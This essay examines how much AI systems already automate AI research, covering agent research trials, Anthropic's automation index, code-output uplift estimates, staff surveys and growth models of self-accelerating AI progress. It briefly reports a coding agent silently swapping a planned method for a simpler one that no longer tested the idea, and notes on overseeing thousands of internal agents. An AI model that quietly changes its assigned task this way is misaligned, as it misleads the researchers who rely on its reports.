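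The nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides a public record of such differences. Since May 2024, contributors have set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new method for adjusting the model's weights, cut the time by 21% in October 2024, and developers have since used it to train far larger models. Cunningham and Shetty compare this with two later patches that AI systems helped to write, which cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Matching Muon's effect on the speedrun alone would take about 23 improvements of 1%.

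The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, since they worked on code that people had already made many times faster. Some large gains didn't need deep ideas. One contributor got a 32% speedup by combining known techniques, and another 30% came from importing an existing tool. An agent that knows the literature well might find improvements like these.

The uneven value of research ideas could even favour AI. A system whose ideas are usually worse than a researcher's can still produce the best one if it has thousands of them, but this only helps if someone can identify that idea with little effort. Average quality can therefore overstate or understate a system's usefulness. It doesn't show whether the system ever has an excellent idea, and it counts bad ideas that would take almost no effort to discard.

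### The choice of problem affects everything after it

In the production model, a firm can value each task separately. Research is closer to the O-ring model, in which doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. The choice of problem matters most because every later task depends on it. Even a perfect experiment is worth little if nobody needed the answer. Unless the earlier choices are good, automating the later tasks therefore brings less benefit than you would expect from their share of working time.

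Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the central questions of two papers. Both had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

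Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, 3,000 dollars of model usage, separate credit for running experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The research team had to fix one software bug, but no other technical obstacle stopped the agents. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

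Both agents also began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' early ideas, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time refining a claim that no suitable detector could be found. Its reviewer called that conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

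Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model usage. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's own software for running agents, and saw many of the same problems. That agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

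This is good evidence about what went wrong in five runs (including two early trials), but weaker evidence about AI research in general. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison. The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team has released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check its interpretation.

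Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had found similar problems with older models. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in six roles, from generating ideas to outlining papers, and Anthropic's Claude models to write the code and text. They started from more than 135 papers and narrowed the generated ideas down to four, on multi-agent learning, models of simulated environments and AI safety. Three of these ideas failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments.

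The fourth became a paper on why one method of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training works poorly. Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one. Three of the paper's four reviewers, including the only human, rated it a borderline accept.

Several of the failures involved judgement. In one project, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below the established benchmark, which made any comparison meaningless. Trehan and Chopra still chose which ideas to pursue, stopped most failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims. They tried each idea with a single implementation and identified the failure modes by observation, so their study can't show how common these problems are or which of their fixes helped.

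### Many results have no price and no quick test

Research often lacks a unit of output as clear as a checked invoice. A paper may look convincing but turn out to be wrong, or look minor but prove useful years later.

Even experts disagree about the quality of finished research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer could also generate many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances. The one success at Agents4Science is therefore weaker evidence about reliability than the three failures that Trehan and Chopra reported with it.

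*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that most of the economic value of research goes to people outside the firm that paid for it. This weakens the incentive to automate research compared with other work. The argument is weaker for an AI company, which benefits directly when its own models become cheaper to train.

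Automation looks nearer in the parts of AI research that have quick tests, such as whether a program runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with designing new model architectures. They also warn that some of the easily checked areas have limited room for improvement. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI research can at most double that. Many alignment tasks are especially hard to check, because a system that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere.

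AI reviewers might eventually provide a cheap test of research quality. In the main experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it noticed many of the flaws that human experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. If AI systems can recognise good research better than they can produce it, companies could use AI reviews as a training signal. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would accept a good one. One of the outside AI review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that too much weight.

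### The list of tasks changes along the way

A firm can list the tasks in making a phone before it makes one. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks appear over time, but the firm knows what the tasks are at any moment. A researcher often learns what the next task is only from the result of the last one.

In the tests that Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations, the agents first had to propose ideas, which they did well. When the early experiments failed, the task changed to redesigning a weak experiment or finding another approach to the question, which the agents did badly. The reviewer of the paper on personality traits observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

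The agents that Trehan and Chopra used sometimes changed the project without being asked. When training was slow in one experiment, the coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. The new code was easier to run but no longer tested the original idea.

A task inventory made in advance will tend to leave out work like this, and so overstate how much of a project AI can do. It can also leave out work that only becomes worthwhile with AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes added to what the company got done without replacing any researcher's work.

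### Experiments need compute as well as labour

In the production model, either a person or a machine does each task. But an AI experiment needs computing power no matter who designs it, and AI workers need computing power too. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing the code for an experiment that takes eight days to run. If AI writes the code instantly, the total time falls only from ten days to eight.

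Epoch AI points out that compute for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing by a factor of about three to four a year. This fits the view that progress depends on experiments, although the similar growth rates don't show how far better thinking could replace experiments. Estimates of how much the need for experiments limits progress vary widely, and none is reliable.

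Choosing experiments better can also save compute. If a laboratory currently needs four of those eight-day experiments to find something useful, an AI system that cut the number to two by helping it choose would save far more time than one that only wrote the code. Knowing which experiments are worth running becomes more valuable as compute gets scarcer.

### Is research taste a lasting exception?

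Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. It includes choosing problems that matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic thinks people still have a comparative advantage here, but has published some evidence that its models are improving at it.

The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model from April 2026.

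These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only cases where the researcher's choice had gone badly. Even 51% is therefore a modest score. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure also applies to the newest model, and the two sets represent all moments in research, the model would beat people overall only if the researcher's choice went badly in more than about two thirds of moments. Anthropic doesn't say how often that happens.

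The judge, Claude, also had the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to estimate how the models' suggestions would have worked out, because nobody carried them out. It may also favor answers that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. But with 129 cases, the rise is only about twice its standard error (treating the two results as independent). It also concerns only the next step in a session, a much smaller decision than what to work on for a year.

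Taste may be slow to automate. Trehan and Chopra note that published papers leave out most failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, so models have little text from which to learn what not to try. Feedback is also slow. A model can practise speeding up code thousands of times a day, but a research programme may take years to succeed or fail.

Anthropic argues that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that AI progress depends less on taste than people think, because major ideas such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. The Muon optimizer is a partial counterexample, since it came from original research on a small project and quickly spread to large models.

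Some failures that look like poor taste are ordinary mistakes. The agents in the shadow evaluations lost track of time, ignored page limits and forgot instructions about how long to explore. Reasoning more before each step had already made their literature reviews and writing better than in the early trials. Developers could plausibly fix many of these problems without giving a model a deeper sense of what makes research important.

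Research taste is a collection of tasks, and AI will probably take over some of them well before others. Companies have thousands of recorded sessions they can use to train and test a model on choosing the next step. They have far fewer examples of choosing a research programme, and the results of each choice take much longer to appear.

People could keep the job of setting research directions for a long time without slowing research much. If it originally took 5% of researchers' time, AI that did everything else instantly could still raise output twentyfold, even with no substitution between tasks. But researchers would then spend all week choosing directions, and they learned to choose by running experiments, which they would now do less. One Anthropic employee already describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been working on.

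## Listing the tasks of AI research and measuring how many AI does

Measuring how much of AI research AI already does requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists usually take their lists from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor database that Frey and Osborne used. It describes about 1,000 jobs, but in too little detail for this purpose. According to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything such a researcher does.

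### Epoch AI's task list

Epoch AI proposed a list of tasks for AI research alone. The list followed interviews in 2024 in which David Owen of Epoch AI asked researchers about automating their work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows Owen in dividing the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

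The new list is much finer, with more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers work such as training models and deploying them to the public. Epoch AI divides it into monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the models that customers use reliable. Monitoring includes watching a model as it trains, catching problems as they emerge, and returning the run to normal.

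Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also went into extra detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method, because people disagree about those. It then gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, for example with looking something up or polishing text, without changing how people work |
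| 2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously from start to finish, with little or no human involvement |

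Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method helps. At level 2, the researcher writes the code with AI suggestions and reads every line. At level 3, AI writes the training script and the analysis, but the researcher decides what to compare. At level 4, the researcher asks for the comparison, corrects the AI once or twice and approves the result.

Epoch AI made the ratings itself and calls them quite subjective. The list also describes how people do research now, and some of those tasks could disappear without AI ever learning to do them. AI systems might not need to write memos to each other, for example. Epoch AI warns that future systems could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case the list would leave out the work that mattered.

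### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied this scale to its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result alongside figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. To build the index, Anthropic collected internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work described in them.

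Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. At that level, AI would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

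The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because the index measures only how much work crossed the threshold, not how much the AI's contribution to each task grew. At least 64% of the work was at level 3 in August, just below the threshold. If many tasks were already close to the threshold in February, a moderate improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of all work past it.

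The 26% figure also doesn't measure uplift. If it were a share of researchers' original time, and AI had sped up nothing else, the uplift formula with σ at 0.5 would give a ceiling of about 1.8 for research as a whole. The true uplift could be higher, because AI also speeds up much of the work at level 3, or lower, because supervising a task at level 4 might take a researcher one minute or half a day.

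Using Claude to rate its own work is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this and the lack of a standard method. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate the later months, that change could explain some of the rise. Using the same model throughout would remove that problem, and having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers would show whether Claude's ratings are too generous.

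Written records also leave out some of the work. A researcher who thinks about a result on the way home and drops a project the next morning may leave one line in Slack, while an agent that runs 50 routine tests leaves pages of text.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the staff said that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon play a larger part. This outside evidence fits the absence of level 5 work in the index and doesn't depend on Claude's ratings, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure.

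### Tasks, hours, spending or value

Mint and Business Today both describe the 26% as a share of Anthropic's AI research "work". That could mean a share of tasks, hours, money or value, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a small project consists of four tasks:

| Task | AI's level | Hours before AI | Spending now | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 4 | 20 | $1,000 | 25% |
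| Plotting results | 4 | 4 | $200 | 5% |
| Running experiments | 3 | 6 | $8,000 | 20% |
| Choosing experiments | 2 | 10 | $800 | 50% |

AI's share of this project on a single day depends on how it is measured. AI leads two of the four tasks, or 50%. Those two tasks used to take 24 of the 40 hours, or 60%. They account for 30% of the value but only 12% of spending, because most of the money goes to compute for the experiments.

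Splitting the tasks differently changes the share of tasks again. If the list has separate entries for loading data, training the model, evaluating it and testing the code, AI leads five of seven tasks, or 71%. The share of hours stays at 60%, because the same hours are spread over more entries.

Weighting by hours doesn't always protect against this. Suppose choosing experiments includes three hours of listing candidates, which AI could lead, and seven hours of picking one. As a single task, choosing experiments is at level 2. If the task list has a separate entry for each part, AI's share of the hours rises from 60% to 68%, even though the work is the same.

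Epoch AI splits tasks that need taste more finely than other tasks, so a simple count of entries gives them more weight than they would have if all work were split the same way. That may be sensible if those tasks are likely to become bottlenecks, but the resulting percentage depends partly on how the tasks were split.

Estimates of uplift should weight each task by the time it took before AI, not the time it takes now, because the task share $s$ in the formula is a share of pre-AI time.

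Original hours are hard to define for work that nobody used to do, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic. Counted as one entry on a task list, the fixes are a small part of one month's engineering, but a person would have needed four years to make them. Neither figure measures their value to the company.

Value would be the most useful weight for many purposes, but it may not divide neatly among tasks. If either the wrong choice of experiment or a serious bug in the code would make a project worthless, all of the project's value depends on each task. Shares that add up to 100%, like those in the table, then require a convention for splitting the value.

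### The share of code that AI writes

Companies began publishing figures on how much of their code AI writes before they began rating tasks. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude's share is far smaller outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of the public changes that developers save on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

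When AI writes a large share of the code, productivity can have risen a lot or not at all. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 90 of them, and instructing it and checking its work takes half as long as writing those 90 lines by hand, the same code takes 55% of the time, so coding is about 1.8 times as fast. If the programmer instead still writes all 100 lines by hand and AI adds 900 lines that nobody needs, AI also writes 90% of the code, but the useful code takes as long to write as before.

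Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. It reasoned that AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code.

### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

The amount of code people produce is more informative than AI's share of it. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used code output to estimate the uplift from AI at Anthropic. The company had reported an eightfold rise in merged code over a 2021 to 2024 baseline, and Kwa inferred that AI coding tools alone had probably more than doubled researchers' output.

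In the simplest version of his model, σ is 1 and coding used to take half of researchers' time. Researchers then keep spending half of their time on coding, so if they produce eight times as much code, they are coding eight times as fast. The uplift on research as a whole is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

Nobody knows that σ is 1, so Kwa also tried other values. Let $M$ be the factor by which code output grew. It is the coding speedup $a$ multiplied by the change in the time people spend on coding. Under the uplift formula, coding's share of working time changes by a factor of $a^{\sigma-1}/U^{\sigma-1}$, so

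$$M=\frac{a^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

With $M$ at 8 and $s$ at 0.5, this equation and the uplift formula together determine both $a$ and $U$ for each value of σ:

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift on research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

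The uplift barely changes with how well extra code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel out. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, people will merge eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees most of their time for other tasks. If extra code is a good substitute, they will merge eight times as much after a much smaller speedup, because they spend more of their time coding.

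This is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to $-\ln M+\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}$, which is zero when $M$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that. If Kwa had known only that coding was eight times as fast per hour, the same model would have given an uplift of 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2.

The coding share matters far more than σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. If coding took only a third of the original time, the uplift with σ at 1 would be $8^{1/3} = 2$.

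Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least 0.5. At lower values, coding would have to be more than 23 times as fast and people would spend less than 17% of their time on it, and he finds neither believable. With σ at 0, code output could at most double. But one reader of Kwa's post pointed out that the argument assumes people write no wasted code, since anyone can merge eight times as much code if most of it does nothing for their research.

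### Why Kwa's colleagues disagree

The basic model assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Kwa relaxes this assumption by letting AI speed up the writing of low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. For example, if low-stakes code used to take half of coding time, developers with AI would now write it about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.5.

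AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. Dividing by 1.83, a rough central figure, reduces Anthropic's increase from 8 times to about 4.4 times, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of between 1.8 and 2.1.

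Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than that, because most of the increase came after the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and newer models don't seem much wordier to him than older ones. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters. His argument about length is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the additional code was useful.

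People at METR produce a lot of code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa mentions a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The model partly accounts for this, because it treats additional code as less valuable as people write more of it. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. If they write more code because it has become more fun, the model's estimate of their productivity will be too high.

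Another reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, and said the main benefit was that each test is cheaper. In that case, code output would rise even if good ideas came no faster.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic produces closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried about who the average includes. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months, so the figure could change because the contributors change.

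If coding took half of the original time, the uplift in the simple model stays above 2 as long as real code output has at least quadrupled. The disagreement is mostly about whether half or more of Anthropic's eightfold increase is padding or low-value code. Evidence from outside Anthropic supports Rush's caution, since Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that software releases rose far less than coding did. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by checking what a random sample of its new code is used for.

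The true uplift may also be higher, because Kwa assumes that AI speeds up nothing except coding. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. After considering all the objections, his central estimate for coding tools alone is about 2.5.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids the problem of counting code, but people find the question hard to answer. In a survey about March 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers one question about how much faster AI had made them and three about how much more value they produced. The workers estimated a gain of roughly 1.4 to 2 times.

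AI can speed up a task by much more than it increases the value of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to produce an extra analysis in one hour. It would have taken ten hours by hand, but the researcher would have been willing to spend only two hours on it. AI made the analysis ten times as fast to produce, but the researcher got two hours' worth of value from one hour of work. People who report the speedup as their uplift will overstate it, especially if AI leads them to take on many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

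Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent said they produced 4 times as much with AI as they would have without it. Some of the gap with METR's survey could be real, because the staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. They also work at a company that builds coding tools and organises its work around them.

Researchers outside Anthropic were sceptical. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* particularly disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, so if they really were working 4 times as fast, Anthropic would already be close to doubling it.

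An earlier staff survey had the same kind of weakness. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that the report's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

METR also had direct evidence that people misjudge their own speed. In its trial in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with AI tools, and the tools have improved enormously since, so the result is weak evidence of uplift today. But it does show that people can sincerely report a speedup when AI has slowed them down. METR later found it hard to repeat the experiment because so many developers refused to work without AI. That suggests they find it valuable,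 but it doesn't measure how much faster it makes them.

Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity gains had risen again by October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains aren't the same as gains for the company.

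METR's own estimate for the company is much lower. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That measures the pace of AI progress, which also depends on compute, so it can't be compared directly with researcher uplift. But an increase from 4 to 12 in seven months is larger than any of the other evidence suggests, and some of it probably reflects how people answer such questions.

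Other researchers will find it difficult to check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this difficulty and said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

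### Measures that could find a bottleneck

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depended on what companies chose to release. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to provide more evidence. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from day-to-day operations, and four from a company's organisation and spending.

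The share of tasks that AI leads can be a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI leads nine of a laboratory's ten tasks and does them ten times as fast. The tenth task, which people still do, used to take 8 hours of a 40-hour week. With no substitution between tasks, a week's worth of research now takes 11.2 hours, an uplift of 3.6, and people spend 71% of that time on the tenth task. If AI then made that task ten times as fast too, the uplift would rise to 10, while the share of tasks led by AI would rise only from 90% to 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that a single human task can hold back progress while most measures show a high level of automation, and that automating the task may barely change those measures.

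A record of how researchers spend their time would show the bottleneck best. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for activities like designing experiments, writing code, instructing AI and reviewing its work. In the example, the record would show the tenth task growing from 20% of the week to 71%.

The same records would help settle the argument about σ. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and now spend 17%, Kwa's model implies σ is about 0.5. If they still spend half, σ is about 1. This would work only if the company had, or could reconstruct, records from before its staff adopted AI, and if their habits hadn't changed for other reasons.

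Time records also miss some things. They leave out thinking that happens away from a computer, and they don't measure effort, although an hour of reviewing difficult code may take more effort than an hour of writing it. They can also hide a shortage of experimental compute, because a researcher whose experiments are waiting for a free machine will usually find other work and still record a full week. A log of how long experiments wait before they start would show the shortage more directly.

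The capital share of research spending is easier to measure. Chan and colleagues define it as spending on compute for research divided by all research spending, including wages. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it can also rise for unrelated reasons. A laboratory that spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff has a capital share of 60%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 75% even if AI hasn't taken over any tasks.

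Breaking compute down by use would help to separate these cases. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much goes to AI systems working inside the company, compared with training, experiments and serving customers. Growth in internal use, especially relative to customer use, would be a better sign of automation than growth in total compute. It still wouldn't show which task people are struggling to keep up with.

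The number of researchers is ambiguous for a different reason. Companies might need fewer people as AI does more, but they might hire more if human work becomes the bottleneck and therefore more valuable. Even a company with 90% of its tasks at level 4 could be hiring as fast as it can.

Even good time records don't show whether AI has taken over a task or people have stopped doing it properly. If researchers spend less time reviewing code, AI may have become a reliable reviewer, or people may be approving changes they haven't read. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose recording defects in AI-generated work, how serious they were, how much human review the work had received and when someone found them. A fall in review time would be reassuring only if serious defects didn't become more common.

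People may see little of this work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that one of its monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review. About 50 of those records went to a person each week.

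## When partial automation makes AI progress speed itself up

The uplift formula takes AI's speed at each task as given. But AI research produces better AI, which can do more of the next round of research or do it faster. Whether this feedback keeps accelerating progress depends on how much research each improvement adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute.

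### Feedback in a growth model

Most models of this feedback start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which for AI usually means the efficiency of algorithms. If $A$ doubles, a company can train an equally capable system with half the compute. $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas get to find as $A$ rises. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, so with constant effort, each 1% rise in $A$ lowers the growth rate by about $\beta$%.

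Now suppose that the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, and that the amount of AI labour is proportional to $A$ because better algorithms get more work out of the same computers. If AI does a task share $s$ and σ is 1, research effort grows in proportion to $A^{s}$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda s-\beta}$$

This rises with $A$ only if $s>\beta/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.8, for example, AI has to do more than 80% of research before progress accelerates by itself. For these values, the table shows what happens on each side of that threshold if the first doubling of $A$ takes a year.

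| Task share done by AI | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 years | 147 years |
| 50% | 1.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 80% | 1 year | 1 year |
| 90% | 0.93 years | 0.54 years |
| 100% | 0.87 years | 0.29 years |

Automating half of research helps a great deal compared with automating none of it, but progress still slows down. Above 80%, the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about 15 years if AI does 90% of research and under 8 if it does all of it. No real process can double infinitely many times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time between generations of AI is very unlikely to shrink to almost nothing, so the growth rate would rise from its human-only level and then settle at a much higher one.

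The threshold is very sensitive to $\lambda/\beta$, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. At 0.83, progress would slow down even if AI did all of the research, whereas at 1.89, automating a 53% share of tasks would be enough to speed it up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from such estimates that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an acceleration, but acknowledges that the data are limited and the models stylised.

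The assumption about AI labour matters just as much. If doubling the efficiency of training lets AI do only 50% more research on the same computers, instead of twice as much, the threshold is higher. If better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, the threshold could be lower.

### When some tasks stay human

The assumption so far that most favours acceleration is that σ is 1, because it lets unlimited amounts of AI labour make up for a shortage of human labour. If σ is below 1 and people have to do a fixed share of the tasks, research effort has a ceiling. Ideas keep getting harder to find after effort reaches that ceiling, so the acceleration must end.

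Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5. Research effort can then never exceed 100 times what people would produce alone. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.8, as before, progress accelerates only if a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by more than 0.8%. This happens only while AI labour is between 4 and about 20 times human labour. Below that range AI provides too small a share of the total, and above it the human tasks are too much of a bottleneck.

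Acceleration therefore ends when research effort is 20 times its human-only level, a fifth of the way to the ceiling. By then, the growth rate has risen by only 9%. Research effort keeps increasing after that, but too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. An AI company in this position could be doing far more research than before without anything close to runaway progress.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones laid the foundation for these models in 2017 by adding task automation to a model of economic growth. As Tadepalli explains, they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth because any essential task that lags behind will eventually hold back the rest. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework was an early formal model of how quickly AI might take off. Davidson's framework and later calibrated models set σ between 0.5 and 0.67,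 values at which a fixed set of human tasks would end the acceleration.

### A shrinking set of human tasks

However, AI may come to automate more than 90% of tasks. In the example, halving the share of tasks that only people can do, from 10% to 5%, raises the ceiling on research effort from 100 times to 400 times the human-only level. If better AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, the ceiling can keep rising without full automation.

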